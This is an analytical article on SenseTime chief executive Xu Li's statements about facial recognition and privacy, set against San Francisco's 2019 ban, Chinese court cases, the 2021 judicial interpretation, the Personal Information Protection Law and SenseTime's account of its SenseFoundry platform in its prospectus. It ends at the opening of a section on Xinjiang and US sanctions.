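# Xu Li on facial recognition, privacy and China's rules on biometric data

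## Xu Li's case for regulation before the 2021 rules, 2018 to 2019

Xu Li is the co-founder and chief executive of SenseTime, a Chinese artificial intelligence company that built its business on facial recognition, which identifies people from images of their faces. He studied in Shanghai and earned a doctorate at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2010, according to CogX's *Xu Li*, a conference biography. In 2014 he and Tang Xiaoou, a professor at the university, turned a research project there into SenseTime. By October 2018, Fortune reported, the company was worth at least $4.5 billion and more than 40 municipal police forces had bought its surveillance systems. It also sold to phone makers, carmakers, banks and shops. Its product for city authorities, SenseFoundry, is software that analyses camera footage. The United States put SenseTime on a trade blacklist in October 2019.

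Xu spoke to reporters about privacy and regulation on three occasions in 2018 and 2019, before China had detailed rules on facial recognition. A court interpretation and a privacy law followed in 2021, and dedicated Measures took effect in June 2025.

### How facial recognition works

The US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in a picture, then crops and shrinks it, often to as little as 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network turns those pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on labelled photographs until pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Finally, a comparator calculates a similarity score for two templates.

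No two photographs of a face are identical, so the system scores how similar they are, and the operator sets a threshold above which a score counts as a match. A higher threshold wrongly matches fewer strangers, but it also rejects more genuine pairs, especially when one of the photographs is blurred or badly lit.

Templates also need protection, because an attacker can, with some difficulty, reconstruct something resembling the original face from one, and because templates can reveal traits such as sex. "Facial information" here therefore covers any biometric data about the face of an identified or identifiable person, including templates as well as photographs, but excludes anonymised data.

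One-to-one verification compares a face with one stored record to confirm that a person is who they say they are, as when a phone unlocks. One-to-many identification compares a face with many stored records to find out who a person is, as when police check a photograph against a database of suspects.

Errors grow with the size of the database. The US standards agency NIST gives the arithmetic in NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. Let FMR be the chance that two different people score above the threshold in a single comparison, and let N be the number of records. The chance that a search for someone who is not in the database produces at least one false match is then

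1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when that product is small.

Suppose the false match rate is one in a million per comparison. A stranger who picks up a locked phone has a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. If a railway station checks 50,000 passengers a day against a watchlist of 10,000 people, each passenger has about a 1% chance of a false match, which produces about 500 false alarms a day. Most one-to-many algorithms have a higher error rate as the database grows, and NIST links to one of SenseTime's as its example. A significant minority keep the error rate steady.

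Police often use no threshold. The software returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, whether or not the person is in the database, and an officer decides whether any of them match. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes a classifier, intended to prevent wrongful arrests, that predicts whether the top candidate is a true match.

Better accuracy would not settle the privacy question, however. Someone who unlocks a phone with their face knows about the comparison and has usually chosen it, but someone who walks past a camera may not know about it and cannot realistically keep their face hidden in public. The National Academies add that operators can run a search at a distance, or years later on stored video, and so build a record of someone's movements and associations at very little cost. That record would be more complete if the system were perfectly accurate.

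### Crowds, doors and dumplings

Xu's longest comments on personal data come from an interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, soon after SenseTime announced a $600 million funding round in April 2018. KrASIA published an edited English translation titled *How to make money from the digitization of the physical world?*, and the interview is largely about that question. The interviewer asked about data on crowds, which the translation calls "data of mass profile", and data on individuals.

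Xu said that crowd data makes forecasts possible. A city can predict how many passengers will use an entrance over the next 24 hours and direct traffic accordingly. Personal data allows customers to be treated differently. A route planner uses both kinds of data because it needs a traffic forecast as well as the driver's preferences and planned stops.

When asked which kind of data was further ahead commercially, Xu chose crowd data, because it "involves no personal data" and is easier to manage. He said personal data is sensitive and so hard to commercialise, though he did not call it impossible. He gave the example of a company that knows where someone lives and that their door is broken, so it advertises doors to them. The owner is startled and begins to suspect constant surveillance. Xu concluded that this cannot form a working business model.

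Xu's argument is about sales. He criticized the door seller for frightening the customer, but did not say that the company should not have known about the door. His objection would not apply to a firm that used the same knowledge more discreetly.

He gave a second example to show an acceptable alternative. He said a proper user profile holds a person's attributes but not their identity. A company could promote dumplings to someone who looks as if they come from northeast China without knowing who they are.

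The example is technically sound for a single encounter. Guessing an attribute from a face takes one image, whereas recognition takes two, and the National Academies treat them as different technologies for that reason. A shop could use a screen to guess a customer's attributes and show dumplings in response, without keeping any data. But a profile is useful only if the company can find the same customer again, which requires a face template, a phone or an account. The profile then still points to one person, even without a name. The 2021 privacy law addressed the legal question of whether such a profile counts as personal information.

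Xu's forecast about cameras is harder to reconcile with his preference for crowd data. He expected the fixed security cameras in buildings and airports to "definitely be interconnected" and data to flow freely between places. SenseTime would supply what he called a universal language, a standard way to describe people and objects by details such as hair colour, hometown and clothes. A single camera that counts heads produces crowd data, but linked cameras that share a description of the same person can record that person's route through the city, with or without a name. In the published translation, he put no limit on linking cameras.

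He did suggest one safeguard, masking data by removing or obscuring identifying details before sharing it. He said companies would not simply hand their data to each other, so the government might take the central role. It could mask the data it holds, release it on an open platform and encourage others to contribute. He insisted that participation be voluntary. He did not say how thorough the masking should be, which matters because a record of someone's daily journeys can identify them even without their name.

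### Standards and "trust levels"

In September 2018, on the sidelines of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xu turned from data to the quality of the technology. His comments appeared the following month in the South China Morning Post's *China's latest AI champion says technical standards needed for healthy development*. "Champion" referred to SenseTime, which Beijing had picked to lead national work on intelligent vision.

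Xu began by recalling that when he first offered facial recognition to Chinese immigration officials, one told him that they had known about it for 20 years and that it was only 53% accurate, even combined with fingerprints. Xu replied that this was no better than tossing a coin. By 2018 SenseTime had equipped more than 40 railway stations and several airports with the technology, and the newspaper described its accuracy as near perfect. The officials had no common standard for measuring how much the technology had improved.

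Xu argued that national standards would let buyers judge risk much as lenders judge creditworthiness. Suppliers would receive different "trust levels", with the highest for financial security and the lowest for entertainment. Until then, each customer had set its own requirements, so shared standards would also let companies compete on equal terms. Xu did not mind whether China or the United States wrote the standards, and he thought each country could adapt them.

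This is a sensible proposal for a market in which buyers cannot tell good software from bad, but it protects the person being scanned only indirectly. A bank that buys from a top-rated supplier will let fewer impostors into its customers' accounts. However, a trust level rates the supplier, not whether a shop or a police force should be collecting faces at all. A scale that runs from payments to entertainment also has no obvious category for searching a crowd.

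In the same conversation Xu rejected the idea that Chinese AI start-ups depend mostly on government contracts. He said such contracts brought in about 20% of SenseTime's revenue, or a little over 30% with indirect dealings. Overseas customers, none of them governments, accounted for another 20%. The gap between the two government figures may reflect the company's practice of selling security products through system integrators, firms that assemble other companies' software into a finished installation. Xu described this practice in the first half of the 36Kr interview, KrASIA's *$600 million on two things*. Even on his own figures, then, close to a third of the business depended on the state. Fortune's *Xu Li*, a short 2018 profile, called the Chinese government "a big customer".

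### San Francisco's ban and Xu's answer

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to stop the city's own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. San Francisco was the first US city to do so, according to Engadget's *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition* (2019). The ordinance, *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), begins with the board's reasons. The supervisors found that the danger facial recognition poses to civil rights and civil liberties "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". They expected it to worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of continuous government monitoring. They also recorded that governments had historically used surveillance more on some groups than on others, including groups defined by race, religion or political view.

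The ban applied only to city departments, so private companies could still use facial recognition, and it exempted federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port. Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who sponsored it, denied that it was an anti-technology policy (World Economic Forum, 2019).

Xu responded the next day at a company event in Beijing. "Governments should craft regulations, instead of restricting use," he said, as Dai reported in *Cities should regulate facial recognition instead of banning it*. He wanted standard guidelines on the conditions for using such technologies, called new rules "crucial" to wider adoption, and expected San Francisco to be the "exception". Microsoft, another seller of the technology, had called for government regulation of facial recognition in July 2018.

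There is a good argument for Xu's position. A failed phone unlock and a wrongful arrest are very different harms, and the National Academies accept that this makes blanket rules difficult. A ban also gives up real benefits, such as leads in missing-person cases. But in the published remarks, Xu did not make this argument, name any condition he would accept, or address the board's points about race and monitoring.

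The supervisors had considered regulation, since most of their ordinance regulates other surveillance tools. Before using licence plate readers, surveillance cameras or similar equipment, a department must submit an impact report, hold a public hearing and get the board's approval for a written policy. The board judged that process adequate for those tools but not for facial recognition. So its disagreement with Xu is about whether a government can be trusted to make its own police follow the conditions it sets.

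His prediction has held up moderately well in San Francisco. The ban remains in the city code published by American Legal Publishing, now with exceptions for devices that come with facial recognition built in. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which lets the police use other new surveillance tools for up to a year before submitting a policy. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) argues that the measure and the spread of private surveillance have made the ban ineffective.

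At the time, China had general rules on personal data but no statute devoted to facial recognition. The main one was the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017 and translated in DigiChina's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2018). It required network operators to disclose why and how they collected personal information, including biometric data, and to obtain consent. They could share data without consent once nobody could trace it to an individual, and Xu's masked government data would have had to meet that standard. People could also sue under consumer law. In November 2019 the press reported that a law professor in eastern China had done so against a wildlife park that required visitors to scan their faces.

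### The national standard of November 2019

That same month SenseTime gained a leading role in writing a national standard for facial recognition. This may have resulted from Xu's appeal in Shanghai a year earlier. In 2018, Biometric Update's *SenseTime CEO says technical standards critical for AI industry growth* had suggested that the company's champion status might soon lead to action on his request.

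The official record suggests that the standards work had a more routine origin. According to the China Electronics Standardization Institute's *Biometric Recognition White Paper* (2019), the work belonged to a biometrics subcommittee set up in April 2013, a year before SenseTime existed. The subcommittee had already issued 40 national standards. It had set up a working group on mobile devices in 2016 and another on genome recognition in 2018, and it elected new members in July 2019. In November it created four more groups, for faces, irises, veins and behaviour. The face group looks like one part of a long programme, and nothing in the white paper connects it with Xu's remarks. SenseTime helped write the white paper, so the company had influence inside the process, but that is not evidence that Xu's call for standards started the process.

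Accounts also differ on how SenseTime came to lead the group. Ding (2019) wrote in *Government Asks SenseTime to Lead Plans for National Facial-Recognition Standards* that the government had appointed the company. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies seek to standardize facial recognition* reported that it was "elected". Both relied on SenseTime's own announcement of 27 November, and Ding could not reach the parent committee for comment. The other members included Tencent, Ant Financial, Xiaomi and the camera maker Dahua, so companies that sold or used the technology would draft its standard.

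In its announcement, the company went further than Xu had in 2018. It blamed identity theft and fraud on the lack of rules for technical accuracy, which was close to his own theme. It also cited the security risks of not regulating how companies collect, store and use facial data, according to Sixth Tone's *27 Companies Drafting China's First National Facial Recognition Standard* (2019). These were the company's words, not Xu's. A SenseTime spokesperson could not yet say whether the standard would be legally binding.

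## The court interpretation and the Personal Information Protection Law, 2021

### The safari park and the shop cameras

Guo Bing, the professor who sued over face scans in 2019, teaches law at Zhejiang Sci-Tech University in Hangzhou. That April he bought an annual pass to Hangzhou Safari Park for himself and his wife, and the park took their fingerprints and photographs. In October it shut its fingerprint gates and told pass holders they could not enter without registering their faces. Guo refused and went to court. He brought the case partly to make a point, according to China Justice Observer's *China's First Facial Recognition Case* (2021), and while the privacy law was being drafted, he also proposed stricter limits on facial recognition.

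In November 2020 a district court ordered the park to delete Guo's photograph and pay him 1,038 yuan, less than the 1,360 yuan he had paid for the pass. The judges accepted faster entry as a legitimate reason to collect biometric data, but Guo had agreed only to fingerprints. On 9 April 2021 an appeal court told the park to delete the fingerprints too, since it no longer used them. The South China Morning Post reported that the appeal judges did not examine whether the park could keep turning away visitors who refused a scan. Guo called a verdict that only deleted his data "basically a waste of paper", according to Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, largely agreed, arguing in *A Legal Analysis of the Judgment in the "First Facial Recognition Case"* (2022) that both courts had read the law selectively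 in favour of industry, and that the result would neither encourage other people to sue nor deter companies.

In March 2021, a few weeks before the appeal judgment, state television exposed shops that scanned customers' faces. Cao's *Supreme court interpretation outlines facial recognition infringements* (2021) linked the court's new rules to that broadcast. People's Daily's *New Measures to Protect Facial Information* (2025) describes a home-renovation company whose cameras captured each customer's face at the door. The company then knew which branches the customer visited, how often, and how they had haggled. Li, Hu and Wang explain in *Research on Facial Recognition and Personal Information Protection* that property developers' sales offices checked whether a buyer's face was already on file, because developers owed agents no commission for bringing in someone who had already visited.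 These companies resembled the door seller in Xu's 2018 interview, except that their customers did not know about the scanning.

### The court interpretation

The Supreme People's Court published its rules for civil cases about facial recognition on 28 July 2021, and they took effect on 1 August. The rules are a judicial interpretation, which instructs lower courts on how to apply existing statutes, mainly the Civil Code, and cannot go beyond them. *You have a choice*, in the South China Morning Post, quotes He Yuan, a data law scholar in Shanghai, as saying the court "was in a hurry" and could not wait for the privacy law, which was only weeks away.

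Article 2 lists the acts that infringe a person's rights. The first applies to a handler, the party that decides why and how to process personal information. A handler infringes by using facial recognition to verify, recognise or analyse faces in business and public premises, such as hotels, shopping malls, banks, stations, airports and stadiums, "in violation of laws and administrative regulations", as China Justice Observer's *Provisions on Several Issues Concerning the Application of Law* (2021) words it. A scan in a mall is therefore not unlawful in itself. Other items on the list are more useful to a claimant because they name specific failures. According to Dentons' *China's Highest Court Clarifies Judicial Rules In Civil Disputes* (2021), these include failing to disclose the rules for processing, going beyond the stated purpose, losing the data through poor security, and relying on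 consent without obtaining separate consent.

Separate consent is consent to one kind of processing alone. Under Article 4, consent is invalid if the handler bundles it with other permissions, requires it for a service that does not need facial data, or obtains it through any other open or disguised pressure. Someone who must accept ten permissions with one tap can refuse the face scan only by giving up the whole service, so the tap does not show that they agreed to the scan. Article 4 would have helped Guo, because the park had admitted visitors by fingerprint for months and so did not need to scan their faces. But the interpretation does not apply to processing before August 2021, as Garrigues' *China’s Supreme People’s Court sets rules for facial recognition technology* points out.

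The handler has to prove that it had valid consent, disclosed its rules and followed them, as well as any defence it raises. Dentons doubted that this would do much to ease the burden on claimants. Many people who win privacy cases receive only nominal damages, so Article 8 lets courts add reasonable legal and investigation costs. Article 9 allows temporary injunctions, which can give claimants faster relief.

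Article 10 covers residential compounds, where property managers had been replacing keys and cards with face scanners. If a manager makes facial recognition the only way in and a resident objects, the courts must support the resident's request for a reasonable alternative. A tenant named Gu Cheng used this rule in Tianjin. He had let the management company scan his face when he moved in, but later objected repeatedly that he had no other way through the gate. The trial court rejected his claim, partly because he could not show that the company had leaked or misused his data. The Tianjin No. 1 Intermediate People's Court reversed that decision in *Gu Cheng v. Lanzhou Chengguan Property Services* (2022).

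The appeal judges saw nothing unlawful in the gate itself. The company had introduced it with residents' consent in a crowded compound, and it had helped with epidemic control. But the judges held that approval from the owners' committee did not justify denying Gu an alternative, and the company had no evidence that epidemic rules required face scans. The company had to delete Gu's data, pay 6,200 yuan in legal fees and give him a way to enter without a face scan, which Guo had not won.

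A handler has a defence if it needed the data to respond to a public health emergency, or to protect someone's life, health or property in an emergency. Reasonable news reporting in the public interest is also a defence, as is reasonable processing within the scope of the person's consent. The broadest defence covers facial recognition in public places for public security, if the operator follows the relevant rules. The interpretation governs only civil disputes, so it did not change police powers.

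### Personal information and sensitive information

China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Article 4 defines personal information as all kinds of recorded information "related to identified or identifiable natural persons" (*Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021). This definition is wider than the Civil Code's, which covers information that can identify someone alone or in combination with other information. The civil law scholar Wang Liming draws attention to the change in *Highlights and Application of the Personal Information Protection Law*, explaining that much online data cannot directly reveal a name, address or phone number but still affects the person greatly.

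Anonymised information falls outside the law. Under Article 73, anonymisation must make it impossible to identify specific people or restore the data. De-identification is weaker, because someone with additional information can still identify the person. A shop that replaces customers' names with numbers and keeps the key in another file has de-identified its records, and the law still applies to them. If the shop keeps only daily visitor totals, it has anonymised the data.

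Article 28 classes biometric data as sensitive, along with medical records, financial accounts and individual location tracking. A handler may process sensitive information only if it has a specific purpose and a real need, and protects the information strictly. Article 29 also requires the person's separate consent, and Article 30 requires the handler to explain why it needs the data and how the processing may affect the person.

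Lawyers disagree about whether Article 29 makes separate consent compulsory in every case. Article 13 lists other grounds for processing that do not require consent, including contracts and statutory duties. An earlier draft of Article 29 applied only to processing "based on individual consent", but the final text dropped those words. Duan, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *A New Chapter in the Spotlight*, say this could mean either that consent is now the only ground for processing sensitive data, or that the other grounds survive and Article 29 only raises the standard where a handler relies on consent. They prefer the second, more permissive reading because the law defines sensitive data so broadly. Wang (2022), in *Basic Issues in the Protection of Sensitive Personal Information*, summarises the rule as a specific purpose plus separate consent, which sounds stricter. The permissive reading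 fits the rest of the law better, because if consent were the only ground, a hospital could not read an unconscious patient's records in an emergency.

### Cameras, suppliers and penalties

Article 26 allows cameras and identification equipment in public places for public security, but the English versions differ on how strict the rule is. Creemers and Webster's translation allows installation "as required to safeguard public security", while the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) allows it "only when it is necessary". The Chinese word 必需 means "necessary", which supports the stricter version. The operator must also put up clear signs and may use the images and identifying data only for public security, unless the person gives separate consent to another use.

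The article applies to more than just the police, and it covers ordinary cameras as well as face scanners. The court interpretation was narrower. In *New Facial Recognition Rules Promote the Correct Use of New Technology*, Zuo stressed that the interpretation restricted facial recognition but not cameras, which can do some jobs without collecting biometric data.

Many handlers buy their technology from other companies, so the law distinguishes a handler from an entrusted party, which processes personal information on the handler's behalf and within its instructions. Under Article 21, the two must agree on the purpose, method and duration of the processing and on how the data will be protected, and the handler must supervise the work. The entrusted party may not use the data for anything else or subcontract the work without the handler's permission, and it must return or delete the data when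 the contract ends. Article 59 also requires it to keep the data secure and help the handler comply with the law. A supplier that used a client's face data to improve its own product without permission would exceed its instructions, and because it would be choosing its own purpose, it would start to resemble a handler. A company that only sells software and never processes the data is neither a handler nor an entrusted party.

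Before processing sensitive information or entrusting data to someone else, a handler must assess whether its plan is lawful and necessary, what risks it creates, and whether the safeguards match those risks. It must keep the assessment report for at least three years (Articles 55 and 56). Regulators can order a violator to correct its conduct and confiscate illegal income. Under Article 66, a company that refuses to correct its conduct faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, and in grave cases the limit rises to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue. Managers can be personally liable for up to 1 million yuan. Under Article 69, a handler that has caused harm must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

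### A shop and a police camera on the same street

Suppose a clothes shop uses a camera at the door to recognise returning customers, through one-to-many identification against the faces on file. Because the purpose is sales, the shop cannot rely on the public security defence or Article 26. A face scan is also not necessary for buying clothes, so the shop would need customers' separate consent.

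A notice on the door would not be enough. Bird & Bird's *What You Need to Know When Using Facial Recognition Technology in China?* describes an enforcement case in which a property company put up signs and display boards about its face collection. The authority still found an infringement, because the company had neither stated the true purpose, method and scope of the collection nor obtained consent.

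The shop's system must scan everyone who walks in to find the customers who have agreed, so it also processes the faces of those who have not. To avoid this, Zhong Lun's *Analysis of Regulatory Requirements and Key Points of Compliance in Face Recognition* suggests a screen that starts recognition only when someone clicks to consent or stands in a marked area. The shop would still have to serve customers who refuse (Article 16), let others withdraw their consent (Article 15) and complete an impact assessment. If an outside company stored the templates on the shop's instructions, that company would be an entrusted party. In a lawsuit under the court interpretation, the shop would have to prove that it had obtained consent.

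Now suppose the police mount a camera outside and compare passers-by with a list of wanted suspects. The technology may be identical, but the public security defence in the court interpretation would probably defeat a civil claim, if a court heard one at all. Under PIPL the police can rely on their statutory duties instead of consent, at least on the permissive reading of Article 29. They still have to show that the camera is necessary, put up a sign, keep within their legal powers and assess the impact in advance. Article 26 would also bar them from giving the footage to the clothes shop for marketing without separate consent from everyone filmed.

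### Xu's profile without an identity

In 2018, three years before PIPL, Xu recommended profiles with attributes but no identity as good business practice, so he cannot have misread the law. But such a profile would fall outside PIPL only if removing the identity also anonymised the data, which it usually does not.

The most favourable case for Xu is the dumpling screen that keeps no data. Even then, the camera collects and uses a picture of an identifiable person, and both count as processing under Article 4. Zhong Lun treats this kind of face analysis as processing personal information even when the system does not try to identify anyone. Article 2 of the court interpretation likewise covers both analysing and recognising faces. It is less certain whether the shop also needs separate consent. Zhong Lun classes features extracted for recognition as sensitive, but says that whether an ordinary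 face image is sensitive depends on the image and how the handler uses it.

The case against Xu is much stronger once the shop keeps the profile. Anything that links a customer's second visit to the first makes the record personal information under Article 4, and a face template also makes it sensitive. The linked cameras Xu predicted would raise another problem, because Article 28 also classes location tracking as sensitive. His distinction works for the crowd data he preferred commercially, provided the operator keeps only totals and nobody can recover individuals from them.

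### How far the law binds the state

Article 33 applies PIPL to state bodies. They may process personal information only within their legal powers and as far as their duties require, and they must store it in mainland China. Article 35 obliges them to notify people unless the law requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary, or notice would obstruct their work. Article 37 extends these rules to other organisations that the law authorises to manage public affairs.

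Wang regards these as real limits. He emphasises that a state body must have a statutory duty and follow the legal procedure, and he treats the exceptions to notice as a closed list. Zhao Jingwu, of Beihang University, takes a similar view of cameras. In *Weighing Interests and Determining Legality in the Use of Facial Recognition*, Zhao (2024) argues that a public security purpose does not automatically make facial recognition in a public place lawful, and that the effects on individuals, industry, users and the wider public must all be weighed. *Balancing Individual Rights and Public Interests in Protecting Biometric Information* proposes proportionality as the individual's main defence against excessive intrusion by government agencies.

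*The Technical Power and Regulation of Digital Personal Identification* is more sceptical, arguing that existing rules do too little to limit the power the technology gives its users. The text of PIPL gives this view some support. The law does not define "public security". In 2021 the traffic authority in Shenzhen was using facial recognition to name and shame jaywalkers, as the South China Morning Post reported, and it is hard to tell from Article 26 whether this would count as public security. A police force can also decide for itself, at least initially, that a notice would obstruct its work.

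Enforcement against state bodies is also weaker. The large fines in Article 66 are aimed at businesses, whereas Article 68 has a state body's superiors or the data protection authorities deal with its failures by ordering corrections and disciplining the officials responsible. For police cameras, PIPL also has no equivalent of the public hearings and board votes in San Francisco's ordinance.

Wang and Zhao are therefore right that the law binds the police, but the sceptics are more convincing in doubting that a passer-by could make them obey it. Much depended on specific rules for facial recognition that were still to come, which Article 62 assigned to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of personal data.

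## SenseFoundry and who answers for the data, 2021

SenseTime issued the prospectus for its Hong Kong share offering on 7 December 2021, five weeks after PIPL took effect. The prospectus describes SenseFoundry in detail and explains why the company thought the cities using the platform should answer for the data. The wording is the company's, though Xu was both its chairman and chief executive at the time.

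### What the platform does

SenseFoundry runs on cloud servers and connects to a city's cameras and other sensors. The software builds a 3D digital copy of the streets. Its AI models turn what SenseTime calls "raw and real-time city visual data" into records of what is happening and where, and place each record on the copy. The platform then opens a case, sends it to the responsible staff and checks that they have dealt with it.

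The platform contained more than 14,000 models, each a separate program that recognises a particular pattern, such as smoke or a missing manhole cover. The number therefore mostly reflects how many different things a city might want to detect. By June 2021, 119 cities had the platform, up from 21 at the end of 2018. Of these, 115 were in China, and the others were Singapore, Dubai, Riyadh and Kuala Lumpur. The platform is still on sale, and Shao (2025), in *SenseTime unveils upgraded SenseFoundry platform*, reports that the company presented a major upgrade in December 2025.

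Many of the uses in the prospectus have little to do with identifying people. The platform checks fire hydrants and road signs, finds illegally parked cars and predicts which underpasses will flood. Other uses involve watching people, such as measuring crowds at tourist attractions, tracking people who loiter near restricted areas and sending alerts about smoking in the wrong place. A chart of applications also lists "public security management" without explaining it.

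Traffic police in "City C", an unnamed city of more than 17 million people in southern China, used SenseFoundry to catch moped riders who broke the rules. The system identified about 50,000 violations. Between December 2020 and January 2021, monthly violations fell from 1,800 to about 800, and the share of riders and passengers wearing helmets rose from 44% to 94%.

These are SenseTime's own figures. They compare one month with the next and include no city without the software, so they cannot show how much of the change came from SenseFoundry rather than, say, extra police on the streets. SenseTime also does not explain how the police traced a rider after a camera spotted a violation. They might have used the number plate or the rider's face.

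The prospectus hardly mentions faces when it describes what cities do with the platform, but two technical details suggest that facial recognition was part of it. SenseTime collected "facial identification data" to develop SenseFoundry. The platform also had a search engine for "city-grade information matching", which could search a database of 100 billion features. Face templates are one kind of feature, so the engine could do one-to-many identification, though it could equally match vehicles. The 100 billion figure is a capacity, enough for about 70 entries for every person in China, and not a count of records in any city.

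### Why SenseTime said the cities were responsible

When SenseTime first filed for the offering in August 2021, it called China's privacy and data laws "complex and evolving" (Fortune, 2021). By December it described its position under them fairly confidently.

In its prospectus, SenseTime says that it does not "acquire or process customer data" when it provides SenseFoundry. The company says that cities may collect data through the product, and that they store and control whatever they collect.

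Under the contracts it describes, customers promise to follow the laws on data security and personal rights. If someone sues SenseTime because a city failed to obtain valid consent, the city must handle the dispute, or help SenseTime defend itself and cover the damages. SenseTime can also end the contract.

The city may not have needed consent anyway. SenseTime cites PIPL's public security ground for cameras, and the Civil Code, which allows reasonable use of a person's image without consent to protect the public interest. Its Chinese lawyers concluded that its city business had "materially complied" with the law on personal rights. They relied on four points: SenseTime did not voluntarily collect or store city data, it had security measures and certificates, its contracts divided the responsibilities, and nobody had brought a significant lawsuit over the matter in China.

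If this is right, a passer-by who objects to a SenseFoundry camera has no claim against SenseTime and may have none against the city.

The argument works well in the simplest case. If a city installs the software on its own servers and runs it without help, SenseTime is neither a handler nor an entrusted party, so it is not responsible for the data.

SenseTime says only that cities "may not be required" to obtain consent, and only for public security. SenseFoundry also detects litter and unlicensed street stalls, which are hard to describe as public security. For those, a city would have to rely on its statutory duties instead. A city's exemption from consent also doesn't determine whether SenseTime processes the data.

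The contracts do not settle the matter either. An indemnity determines whether SenseTime or the city finally pays, but it does not bind the person on camera, who never signed it. SenseTime evidently thought people might sue it, or it would not have needed the clause. The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of compliance, because someone walking past a camera cannot easily find out whose software is analysing the footage. The lawyers' opinion covered the period since 2018, and PIPL was in force for only the last few weeks of it.

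### Training on the customers' systems

The most serious difficulty is that SenseTime, shortly after denying that it processes customer data, says in the same passage of the prospectus that customers agree to give it data "solely for the purposes of training and upgrading further the AI models". The training takes place on customers' systems, in locations they choose and under their scrutiny.

SenseTime had a good technical reason to want this. Some of the events a city most needs to detect, such as a road caving in, are so rare that no general collection of images contains many examples. SenseTime therefore trained a large general model first and adapted it to each task with a small amount of local data. SenseFoundry also had its own training engine, which automatically updated the models using the results of earlier analysis and records from the city's daily work.

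Under PIPL, SenseTime's role depends on who does the training, not on whose server holds the data. If city employees run the engine, the city is processing the data and SenseTime's denial is correct. If SenseTime's engineers run it, SenseTime is processing data on the city's behalf, which makes it an entrusted party. Under the contracts, customers "provide us with data", which suggests that SenseTime's engineers did at least some of the work. PIPL would not apply if the data showed only potholes, but most street footage has people in it.

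Being an entrusted party would be manageable for SenseTime, because its contracts already resemble the arrangement PIPL requires. They limit the purpose and leave the customer in charge. But SenseTime would have to fulfill the role's duties, and it could not honestly say that it did no processing.

The harder question is who keeps the improved model. If the model stays in the city, SenseTime has done a job for its customer. If SenseTime sells the model to other cities, the company starts to look like a handler and needs its own legal basis. The 2025 Measures exempted algorithm training, but PIPL still applies to it.

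SenseTime says model training happens on customers' systems. In one of its examples, "City B", an "international metropolis", the platform trained models locally with a small amount of data. But the company also describes a "flywheel" in which feedback from each industry improves its central AI system, which in turn improves the products for every other industry. It does not say whether a model trained on one city's data can become part of that cycle.

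SenseTime was more open about its role with business customers. It said that in providing SenseFoundry-Enterprise it processed personal data about its customers' users in real time on public cloud servers, without downloading the data to its own platform. In a general section on privacy, it said that customers "entrust us to process their data" in some projects. SenseTime's undated *Privacy Policy* also says that the company may collect and use people's data when they use a client's product. These statements show that SenseTime understood the role of an entrusted party and accepted it in other work, but they don't prove that it processed personal data for cities, because individual products can have their own policies.

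SenseTime was also a handler itself. For product development, it collected face data from sources that had authorised it directly, and it decided what to do with that data. It said that its training platform masked faces and number plates before using images. Masked images may work for training a model to detect potholes, but training a facial recognition model requires visible faces. SenseTime must either have made an exception for face data or meant that it removed the names and left the faces. Removing names would only de-identify the pictures, so PIPL would still protect them.

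So SenseTime's denial was too broad. If the improved models stayed where they were, the company could fairly have said that it did not hold the cities' data and used that data only on the cities' instructions.

### Xu on the "data processor"

Xu gave his own, much shorter account in a Bloomberg interview recorded in early December 2021 and broadcast on 30 December, the day SenseTime's shares began trading. The transcript, *SenseTime CEO on IPO, Regulations* (2021), comes from a website that collects interviews with executives, so its wording may not be exact.

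The interviewer asked what SenseTime was doing to comply with China's new data security laws. Xu replied that the company attached great importance to data security and that, "to some extent, the owner of data is the data processor". But he thought even technology suppliers should understand how to process data safely, and that SenseTime should work with other companies on industry standards. He did not name any specific step SenseTime had taken to comply.

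By his remark about the processor, Xu almost certainly meant that responsibility lies mainly with the customer who has the data, which is also the position in the prospectus. In Chinese law, the term usually translated as "processor", 处理者, means the handler. The remark is confusing in English because a processor in European law works on someone else's instructions, so Xu would seem to be calling the owner of the data a subordinate.

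His answer still differs from PIPL in one respect, because it depends on who owns the data. Under PIPL, a city is the handler because it decides what its cameras are for, and it would remain the handler even if another company owned the footage. The owner and the handler are usually the same, so the difference rarely matters. It would matter if SenseTime used a city's footage to improve products for other customers. Xu's test would still hold the city responsible, while PIPL would hold SenseTime at least partly responsible.

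He left some room for shared responsibility by saying "to some extent" and by commenting on suppliers. His answer was therefore more careful than the flat denial in the prospectus, though he did not explain how suppliers and customers should divide the work. SenseTime also calls itself "a data processor" in the prospectus. The Chinese sense of the term fits the face data that SenseTime gathered itself, and the European sense fits its cloud services for businesses, but neither fits the claim that it processes no customer data in cities.

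Later in the interview, Bloomberg asked Xu about a year in which Beijing had tightened its control of industries from online games to tutoring. He said that "timely, interactive regulation" helps new industries. In his view, regulators who act too early can misjudge an industry because they do not yet understand the technology, but waiting too long makes new rules painful for companies that have already invested heavily and need more effort to change direction. He said regulators should therefore keep adjusting what they regulate and how.

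Few people would disagree with Xu's principle, but it could support almost any position because he did not say whether the new privacy law had come too early, too late or on time. He also measured the cost of delay in wasted investment. Late regulation does a different kind of harm to people whose faces are already in a database, because they cannot replace their faces as they would a stolen password.

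### Xinjiang and the US sanctions

SenseTime's critics argue that a company that builds surveillance tools shares responsibility for how governments use them, a complaint that goes beyond breaches of privacy law. The US government has made this argument about Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where the authorities have detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims.

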